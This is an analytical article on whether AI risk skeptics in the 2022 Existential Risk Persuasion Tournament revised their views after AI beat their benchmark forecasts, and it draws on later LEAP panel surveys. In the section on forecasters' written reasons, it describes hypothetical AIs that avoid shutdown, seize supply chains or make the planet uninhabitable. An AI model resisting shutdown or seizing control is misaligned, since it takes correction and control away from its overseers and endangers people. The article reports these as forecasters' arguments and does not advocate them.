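# Whether AI risk skeptics updated when their 2022 capability forecasts were beaten

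## Who forecast AI's progress and its dangers in 2022, and what did they say?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the chance that humanity would suffer a catastrophe or die out this century, with separate estimates for artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and other causes. They also made dozens of short-run forecasts, which could be scored within a few years, including some about AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do.

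AI risk skeptics put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at about 1% or less, though that does not mean they see no danger. One belief that can support such a low estimate is the slow-progress premise, which holds that AI capabilities will advance slowly enough to keep catastrophe unlikely this century. By mid-2025, AI systems had exceeded most of the XPT's benchmark forecasts, which made the premise look weaker than it had in 2022. If the failure of that premise should substantially raise their risk estimate, the skeptics had reason to revise it. Whether it should depends on what they forecast in 2022 and the reasons they gave.

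### Superforecasters and domain experts

A superforecaster is a person with a documented record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. The label comes from a series of forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency serving US intelligence, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), 2,800 people signed up for one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock declared the top sixty, or about 2%, superforecasters. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a white paper for the company Good Judgment, also places them in the top 2% of their peers. According to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, the project tracked accuracy, picked out the people who stayed ahead and taught its forecasters about cognitive biases.

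The XPT's other participants were domain experts, whom the organizers chose for their knowledge of a field rather than for a forecasting record. Some specialized in AI, and others in nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Only about thirty AI specialists answered the questions on AI risk.

Published accounts differ on the size of the two groups. A summary of the AI risk results that Hadshar co-wrote with the institute gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its results table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The summary almost certainly swapped the two totals, which should be 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

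Neither group is a random sample. According to the tournament's full report, quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Concern about extinction from AI is common in that movement, so the experts' medians may be higher than those of AI researchers at large. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that the superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI, to distant dates or to unprecedented events.

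### Four stages and an unusual way of keeping score

Participants worked through four stages, forecasting first as individuals and then in teams, where they exchanged arguments and revised their numbers. They wrote rationales for their forecasts, and each team summarized the arguments its members had made. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead them to converge on good estimates. Prize money was meant to encourage honest forecasts.

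For short-run questions, the organizers could wait and compare forecasts with events. That does not work for questions about 2100, still less for questions about extinction, since nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of it. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had written in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

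For every date after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also guessed what the other superforecasters and the other experts would say. Closer guesses earned higher scores. Suppose a participant believed there was a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but guessed that the median superforecaster would say 0.4% and the median AI expert 3%. Those guesses would have been almost exactly right, so the participant would have scored very well whatever the true risk is. The institute paid bonuses to people who both made accurate guesses and wrote persuasive rationales.

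The method rewards people for understanding their peers, which makes sense if those who understand their peers also tend to forecast accurately. There is some evidence that they do on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds over eighty years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a partial check. As the 2030 questions resolve, the institute will look at whether the people who did best on them hold different views about long-term risk.

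### How likely did they think AI catastrophe was?

The organizers asked about two outcomes. An AI catastrophe is an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. AI extinction is an AI-caused fall of the human population below 5,000. The medians below come from Hadshar.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
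| AI catastrophe | AI domain experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI domain experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2100, the median AI expert's estimate was 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Of the two, only the median superforecaster counts as an AI risk skeptic. The ratios are far larger for 2030 (two hundred to one for extinction), but the estimates are so small that the ratios may not mean much.

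The superforecasters took AI seriously compared with other dangers. They gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance, about twice that of an AI catastrophe, but thought AI roughly five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The organizers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when asked, in the survey after the tournament, to divide a hypothetical $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on these risks.

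It is unclear how literally to take a figure like 0.38%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. In a survey of the general public, the median estimate of extinction dropped from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds instead of percentages, as a commenter on Hadshar's summary points out from the full report. An institute employee, responding to the same finding elsewhere, thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, who either had settled views or were used to working with probabilities. That seems plausible, but it is a guess, and the comparison between groups is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

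Reciprocal scores, which measure how well forecasters predicted other people's answers, may be weaker evidence for the low estimates than they appear. The median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters. It was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole, but that top fifth is only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting one another; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, and this may explain their whole advantage. An expert who already shares their outlook would also find them easier to predict.

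### When did they expect powerful AI?

Far fewer people answered the questions about AI timelines. One question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches the full range of human abilities. Definitions of AGI vary, so the organizers asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent machines, would affirm by a given date that it exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports median probabilities from about thirty superforecasters of 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The medians for AI domain experts were 9%, 46% and 87%, but only five answered. Adding experts from other fields brings that sample to between 12 and 15 and lowers the 2030 figure to 3%, but leaves the later figures almost unchanged.

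A second question asked when developers would produce a single "advanced AI" system that meets four tests. It must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to expose it as a machine;
- answer questions well across many fields;
- solve programming problems of the kind employers set in job interviews;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

The median superforecaster said 2060 (90% interval: 2035 to 2120), and the median AI expert said 2046 (2029 to 2100). Nine AI experts and 32 to 34 superforecasters answered.

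These answers do not fit neatly with what participants said a few months later. In a survey after the tournament, which offered no prizes, 78 superforecasters gave a median of 13% for AGI by 2070, now defined as AI that can cheaply substitute for human labor or that transforms the economy as profoundly. That is lower than the 20.5% for Bostrom declaring AGI by 2050. The two are not strictly contradictory, because the wording differs and a philosopher may declare AGI before the economy changes. The same superforecasters' growth forecasts are harder to reconcile. They put the chance of a year in which world output grows by more than 15% at 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, when the later figure should be at least as high because it covers the earlier period too. Hadshar concludes that the forecasters' views appear inconsistent, and it would be unwise to treat any one of these medians as a fixed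 belief that later evidence could clearly refute.

Even so, the timeline medians are relevant to the slow-progress premise. A group that gives AGI a three-in-four chance of arriving by 2100, and human extinction from AI a chance well under 1%, cannot be relying only on AGI failing to arrive this century. It might be relying on AGI arriving late, or it might think that AGI is unlikely to kill everyone once it arrives.

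### The reasons they wrote down

The team summaries contain both kinds of argument. They usually attribute a point to the team's lower or higher forecasters, without separating superforecasters from experts. Superforecasters clustered at the low end, so the arguments for low numbers probably came largely from them, though some experts will have agreed.

The arguments for slow progress were mostly about method. Several teams doubted that AI models would keep improving in line with scaling laws, which relate performance to computing power, data and parameters. One team expected AGI to need "at least one and probably a few paradigm-shifts", and a member of another called current AI research a dead end. Some forecasters pointed to failed predictions of imminent AGI, such as those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. A more unusual suggestion was that attackers, from hostile governments to cryptocurrency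 miners seeking processors, would slow progress by sabotaging data centers or corrupting training data.

Their opponents had evidence against this, and at least some XPT participants knew in 2022 that forecasts of AI progress had recently been too low. One team listed recent systems, including Google's language model PaLM and the program-writing AlphaCode. One member thought most researchers a decade earlier would have considered such systems very unlikely by 2022. The team also cited a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, where forecasters had underpredicted AI progress on most of the benchmarks that came due in 2022.

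Many forecasters also gave low estimates for a reason unrelated to speed, which was that killing nearly everyone would be physically very hard. One team observed that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples who depend on no one else. An AI seeking resources or trying to avoid shutdown would gain little by hunting them down. This is a powerful argument against extinction as the forecasters defined it, because 5,000 survivors would be enough to prevent it. The argument is much weaker against a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, which helps explain why the superforecasters thought AI catastrophe more than five times as likely as AI extinction. Forecasters on the other side replied that an AI could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, without pursuing anyone, for example by lowering the oxygen in the air to prevent metal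 from corroding.

Forecasters with lower estimates also argued that society would respond. Militaries would resist an AI that tried to seize supply chains, governments would regulate, no one would hand over nuclear weapons to a machine, and safety research would grow along with the danger. One forecaster remarked that people tend to underestimate defense when they imagine new threats. Those with higher estimates answered that companies and armies will give AI control because that is efficient, and that people cannot react in time if capabilities jump. Regulators and safety researchers need years to do their work, so a forecaster who counts on them may be assuming slow progress without saying so.

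Finally, some forecasters distrusted the theoretical argument that AI will turn on humanity. The argument rests largely on reasoning about what a highly capable system would want, and they saw little reason to give such reasoning much weight when nothing comparable has ever happened. They started from the very low base rate of events that kill a large part of humanity. One team advised against relying on the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI will probably kill everyone, because in its view he was overconfident and had a record of wrong predictions. Fast progress on benchmarks does not directly address this distrust of the theoretical argument, but it does weaken the claim that people who expected AGI soon have a worse record than people who did not.

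### Four months of argument, little change

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2023 that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and even though they were offered money for persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also found that neither side materially changed the other's views.

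Within each group, the spread of estimates changed over the tournament. For the date of advanced AI, the standard deviation shrank by 38% among superforecasters and grew by 35% among AI experts. For Bostrom's verdict, it shrank by 42% among superforecasters and tripled among experts. Only nine experts answered one question and five the other, so a single person could have produced the expert results. The superforecaster samples are larger, and discussion does seem to have brought superforecasters' estimates closer together, though not closer to the experts'.

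Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions, where they ran little risk of an embarrassing miss. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. These findings concern the worried participants and do less to explain why the superforecasters kept their views.

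Participants had more mundane explanations. According to one reader's account of the report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled that others' notes often seemed hastily written and that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive. Another doubted that a comment thread was good enough for such complex topics. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried more about AI than most of his peers, thought that 59 questions were too many to discuss in enough depth. He would have preferred to focus on cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's estimate of the risk, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. The institute tried something closer to that with a smaller group in 2023.

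McCluskey also recalled, in remarks that a reader quotes beneath Hadshar's summary, that many superforecasters saw the recent advances in AI as the same kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. He said he found no way to get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The superforecasters made their last updates on October 31, 2022, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

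## How far did AI progress outrun the 2022 forecasts?

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. That September, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

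The clearest evidence comes from four questions, three of them about benchmark scores. MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high school mathematics competitions, and models must produce answers themselves instead of picking from a list. *MATH Level 5*, a page from Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, quotes the dataset's creators as saying that standard school methods are not enough to solve most of the problems. In 2021 the best models solved about 7% of the problems, while a Berkeley doctoral student solved about 75% and a former Olympiad gold medalist about 90%.

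MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, from high school to postgraduate level. QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The fourth question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high school students.

The institute reports how much probability each group had given to what happened:

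| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The domain experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The QuALITY result hardly surprised the experts, since they had given it a 43.5% chance, which is close to even odds. The Olympiad result surprised both groups.

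### Reading a probability off a forecast

For questions with a numerical answer, participants gave percentiles instead of a single number. The 50th percentile, or median, is the score that a forecaster thinks the real result is equally likely to be above or below. The 95th percentile is the score that the forecaster thinks the result has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The probability of an outcome here means the chance of a score at least that high, because the chance of any exact score is close to zero.

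Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports some of the percentiles for MATH. The AI experts' median for 2024 was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. If the best score had been 87.5%, halfway between the two, the probability the experts gave to a score at least that high would lie between 5% and 50%. Linear interpolation puts it at 27.5%, though a curve would give a slightly different answer. For any score above 95%, the percentiles show only that the experts thought it less than 5% likely.

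The actual score was higher than 87.5%. Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, records the best MATH score before January 1, 2025 as 94.8% in its question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). That is almost 15 points above the experts' median. On the same straight line, it would have been about 6% likely, well below the 21.4% the institute reports.

Part of the gap may come from how the institute combined the forecasts. If it averaged the experts' probabilities, a few people who expected very high scores would pull the average up while barely moving the group's median. The deadline is also unclear. Steinhardt writes that the tournament asked about 2024 and 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results as predictions for June 2025. Because a record can only rise, a 2024 deadline could mean a lower score and a smaller surprise,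 while a June 2025 deadline would make the gap harder to explain. These uncertainties make the probabilities less precise than their decimal places suggest, but the forecasts were too low with either deadline.

The superforecasters' forecasts for MATH and MMLU were even lower. In August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. The crowd's median for MMLU was 90.2%, so the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MMLU must have been about 90%. OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 86.4% on MMLU by June 2023, eight months after the tournament closed.

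One XPT participant commented on Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before it was public. OpenAI had apparently already achieved part of what the other forecasters were trying to predict.

### The Olympiad gold medal

In July 2025, AI systems from companies including Google DeepMind performed at gold-medal level on that year's Olympiad problems. In 2022, the median superforecaster had expected this to happen in 2035. This miss is more striking than the ones on benchmarks, because Olympiad problems require original proofs and many professional mathematicians would struggle with them.

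Whether the result met the question's wording is somewhat debatable. The Forecasting Research Institute labels its chart of the forecasts as the year in which AI "will win a gold medal", but describes what happened as gold-level performance. The contest is for high school students, so an AI system cannot literally win a medal and can only match a score that would have won a student one. The institute counted that as a yes, which seems the natural reading. A forecaster who had imagined something more formal, such as an AI entering under the same rules as the students, could reasonably object to the 2025 date. The objection would do little to defend a forecast of 2035, since any forecaster who thought AI was thirteen years away from solving the problems that well was still wrong.

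### What the averages mean

The figures of 9.7% and 24.6% are simple averages of the four probabilities in each column, not the chance that all four outcomes would happen. If the outcomes were independent, that chance would be the product of the probabilities, about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts.

But the four outcomes are not independent. A better language model tends to do better at mathematics, exam questions and reading, so a forecaster who underestimates progress on one will probably underestimate the others. If the four outcomes always came together, the chance of all four would be as high as the smallest figure in each column, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The right figure is between that and the one for independent outcomes. The four misses are therefore stronger evidence about the forecasters' judgment than one miss would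 be, but probably much weaker than four independent misses.

Even good forecasters should expect about one result in ten to land in the top tenth of their forecast distribution. This happened to the superforecasters on three of the four questions and to the experts on one. All eight probabilities in the table are below 50%, so neither group overestimated progress on any question.

### An earlier contest with the same result

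In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who helped create the MATH dataset, commissioned the Hypermind contest that one XPT team cited. The participants, whom Hypermind pays for accuracy, predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
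| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, where results fell outside their 90% confidence intervals. Progress on resisting image tampering was slower than they expected. Steinhardt found this pattern worrying because such resistance is closer to a safety property than to a capability.

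The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google published on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of far too low. A single deadline can be misleading, but the forecasts for later years were also too low. The forecasters had expected a score of about 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt had thought was surprisingly high, and Minerva nearly reached it three years early.

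One possible explanation is that the forecasters weren't trying very hard. For each benchmark, 60 to 70 people shared a $5,000 prize pool, or about $80 each for four years of predictions. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter on some questions. To check whether these factors mattered, Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, who used software without the limit. Despite the better pay and software, they also underestimated progress on MATH, giving roughly a 25% chance that scores would beat 50.3% by 2026.

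### Some forecasters adjusted in time

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, when the records turned out to be 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He reports that these results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median forecast of 76.3%, which was also too high. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but again badly missed on MMLU, with a July 2022 median of 72.5%.

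XPT participants could probably have made better forecasts with the information they had. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd made reasonable forecasts from public information in July 2022, and XPT participants could revise theirs until the end of October. The evidence is thin, since it covers two benchmarks over one year, and forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting two or three.

The superforecasters raised their forecasts in later stages of the tournament, but not by enough. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, even though Minerva had already scored 50.3%. Steinhardt attributes this to them missing the Minerva result, perhaps because they ran out of time. One participant cited Steinhardt's first results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

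Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind's forecasters. The ranking was provisional because in 2023 he could compare the XPT forecasts only with newer forecasts, not with 2024 results. He had previously thought, based on casual conversations, that AI researchers underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. He suggests that experts did better in the XPT because they had to write down numbers and had some money at stake, and because those who agree to make forecasts may be better at it. They may also have heard about Minerva sooner.

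Steinhardt's ranking doesn't mean that the experts were well calibrated. Their median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as his 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95%, compared with his 97.5%. The best score by the end of 2024 was just below the experts' 95th percentile. Steinhardt thinks people with little forecasting practice usually make their ranges too narrow.

Scores depend on what a benchmark's rules allow. In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH from a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether to count it. One, who had apparently helped build the dataset, argued that the human scores came from people without calculators and that a short program can solve many competition problems by trying every possible answer. Another replied that the ability to use such tools is part of what people should want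 to measure.

### Why the forecasts were too low

The superforecasters seem to have underestimated how much companies would spend on AI. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $60 million. Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. The superforecasters' forecasts implied that spending would grow 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%.

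The superforecasters also expected slower improvement in algorithms. Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less computing power, and the superforecasters' range implies that this efficiency grows by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year, compared with 1.6 to 4.5 in Epoch's range. The experts' ranges were only a little higher than the superforecasters'. Epoch's figures are uncertain estimates, so the comparison shows a disagreement with specialists more than a measured error. Still, anyone who expects both spending and efficiency to grow slowly will expect slow progress on benchmarks, and the benchmark results suggest that at least one of those expectations was wrong.

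Steinhardt also estimated what produced the gains on MATH between 2022 and 2023, which he put at about 18 points. He attributes roughly 11 points to GPT-4 being larger than Minerva, having more training data and having a better balance between size and data. He attributes another 8 to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, and subtracts a point because GPT-4 had less specialized mathematical training. These figures are guesses, but none of the changes is a new paradigm. Several XPT teams had doubted that scaling would keep improving models, but on MATH it did for at least another year. This doesn't settle whether AGI will need a conceptual breakthrough, since a model can do very well on competition problems without being generally intelligent.

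### The other resolved questions

These are four of the 38 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute scored. The rest covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, climate technology and other measures of AI progress. Across all 38, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants.

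Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

The success of these rules doesn't show that the participants should have used them for AI. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On MATH, the no-change rule would have predicted a score of about 50%, a much worse forecast than the experts' median of 80%. The trend rule is hard to apply to a score that had just jumped from 7% to 50%, because extending that trend would soon give a score above 100%.

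Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts were further off on both questions.

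The superforecasters therefore did not expect slow progress in every technology. The climate results also raise some doubt about whether the experts did better on AI because they understood it better. They may have expected new technology in general to advance quickly, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This is only a possibility, because different people may have counted as experts on the two subjects. The institute also found no consistent relationship between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

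### Harder mathematics tests

MATH is now too easy to distinguish the best models from one another, and researchers have moved on to harder tests such as FrontierMath, a set of problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In October 2025, the best score on a single attempt at the benchmark was 29%, although 57% of the problems had been solved by some model at least once (Burnham, 2025, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). In January 2026, Epoch AI began testing AI on problems that professional mathematicians had seriously attempted and failed to solve (Epoch AI, *AI in math*).

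That same month, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. Within months, after news that AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, the author thought the prediction had failed, but on a closer look decided the case was less clear.

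## Did forecasters come to expect faster AI progress?

The XPT's forecasters underestimated AI, but their misses don't show what they came to expect afterwards. Finding that out requires asking the same people the same question more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun doing this with a newer group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's results suggest that superforecasters expect more from AI than they did in 2025, although the measured change is modest.

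### Who is on the panel

LEAP began monthly surveys in June 2025, and the institute plans to continue them for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts: computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as people who wrote the most-cited AI papers. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, recruited through Good Judgment, and about 1,400 members of the public. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing and earn more for accurate forecasts. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

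Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists took part. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to make the panel resemble the people they had set out to recruit, and their main conclusions stayed the same. But reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, and people who volunteer for monthly surveys about AI may be unusually interested in it.

It is unknown how many LEAP members had also taken part in the XPT. Some of the superforecasters probably had, since both projects drew on the same small community. The XPT's AI questions went mainly to AI specialists, while LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers. Answers from 2022 and 2026 could therefore differ because different people gave them, even if nobody changed their mind. LEAP also started two and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, so it can't measure changes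 in expectations before mid-2025.

The first survey asked about slow progress, but the answers are hard to interpret. The institute described three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, it compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality, and the average expert predicted 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. The institute first reported these figures as probabilities, then corrected the wording after a reader objected. An expert who predicted 28% for the slow scenario could still be almost certain that most panelists would reject it.

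### The same question, nine months apart

The best evidence of a change of mind comes from a question about AI's impact by 2040. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the election forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("technology of the century"), and agriculture is at level 9 ("technology of the millennium"). Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

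The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from 264 experts and superforecasters, who answered in summer 2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, and the institute used these probabilities to calculate the average level each person expected. Someone who thinks levels 7 and 8 are equally likely, and rules out the rest, has an expected level of 7.5.

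| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and ended up roughly where the experts had started. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level, with 38% picking it. By 2026, they most often chose "technology of the century", with 43%. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

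Most people's answers did not change much. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. One level separates credit cards from electricity, so some of the 74% may have changed their minds noticeably. But large falls were almost as common as large rises, which suggests that much of the movement was noise, since people rarely give the same answer twice to such a broad question. The institute's post gives no margin of error for the averages.

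Experts also raised their forecasts for the top of the scale only slightly. In the first survey they gave a 32% chance that AI would reach at least level 9, and in spring 2026 they gave 35%. Each figure includes everyone who answered that survey, so part of the rise may come from a change in who answered.

This is indirect evidence about the slow-progress premise. Impact depends on how widely people use AI as well as what it can do, so a panelist could expect more impact because companies are adopting AI quickly. High impact on this scale can also be good or bad. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. The panel's estimates of catastrophe come from a separate survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

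Panelists also don't think that rapid progress would transform everything. A survey in June and July 2026 did not repeat the impact question, but it asked for forecasts under different speeds of AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. That is a large increase, but far below the explosive growth that some people associate with AGI. The median expert gave growth of 10% or more a one-in-ten chance.

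### When they expect AGI

In the spring 2026 survey, panelists also estimated the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance at 80%. If it happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

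These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% overall chance of arriving by 2050. The median expert also gave a 75% chance that AGI will arrive by 2065 if it arrives before 2100, which makes the overall chance 60%. On a straight line between those two points, the overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057.

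The same arithmetic puts superforecasters' estimate at about 40% by 2047, compared with the 20.5% chance of AGI by 2050 they gave in the XPT. The two questions measure different things, so these figures don't show that their estimate doubled. In 2022 they were predicting when Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists, and nobody knows whether his standard is higher or lower than LEAP's. LEAP's standard isn't entirely clear either. A footnote in the institute's post describes a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which could take years longer than beating the 90th percentile.

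A comparison with the XPT's other timeline question is more informative. A system that meets LEAP's definition could almost certainly pass a two-hour Turing test and solve job-interview programming problems, though it might not learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours. In 2022, superforecasters did not expect a system that could do all three until 2060. In 2026, superforecasters seem to expect LEAP's milestone, which is mostly harder, at around the same time or sooner, even after allowing for the chance that it is never reached. This suggests that superforecasters' timelines shortened, provided that the two groups are similar.

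There is no such sign that experts came to expect faster progress. The XPT's AI experts gave 2046 as the date for the easier milestone, but only nine of them answered. A panel that includes economists and policy researchers may also have always expected slower progress than the XPT's AI experts did.

### Are the newer forecasts still too low?

Forecasters can raise their expectations and still underestimate progress. One test uses data from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI can complete on its own. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it, and a model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time. When the spring 2026 survey opened on April 20, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public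 3.

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast and at least four-fifths of the way from the baseline to the other two forecasts. The forecasts for December could still have been right only if the record barely rose over the remaining seven months.

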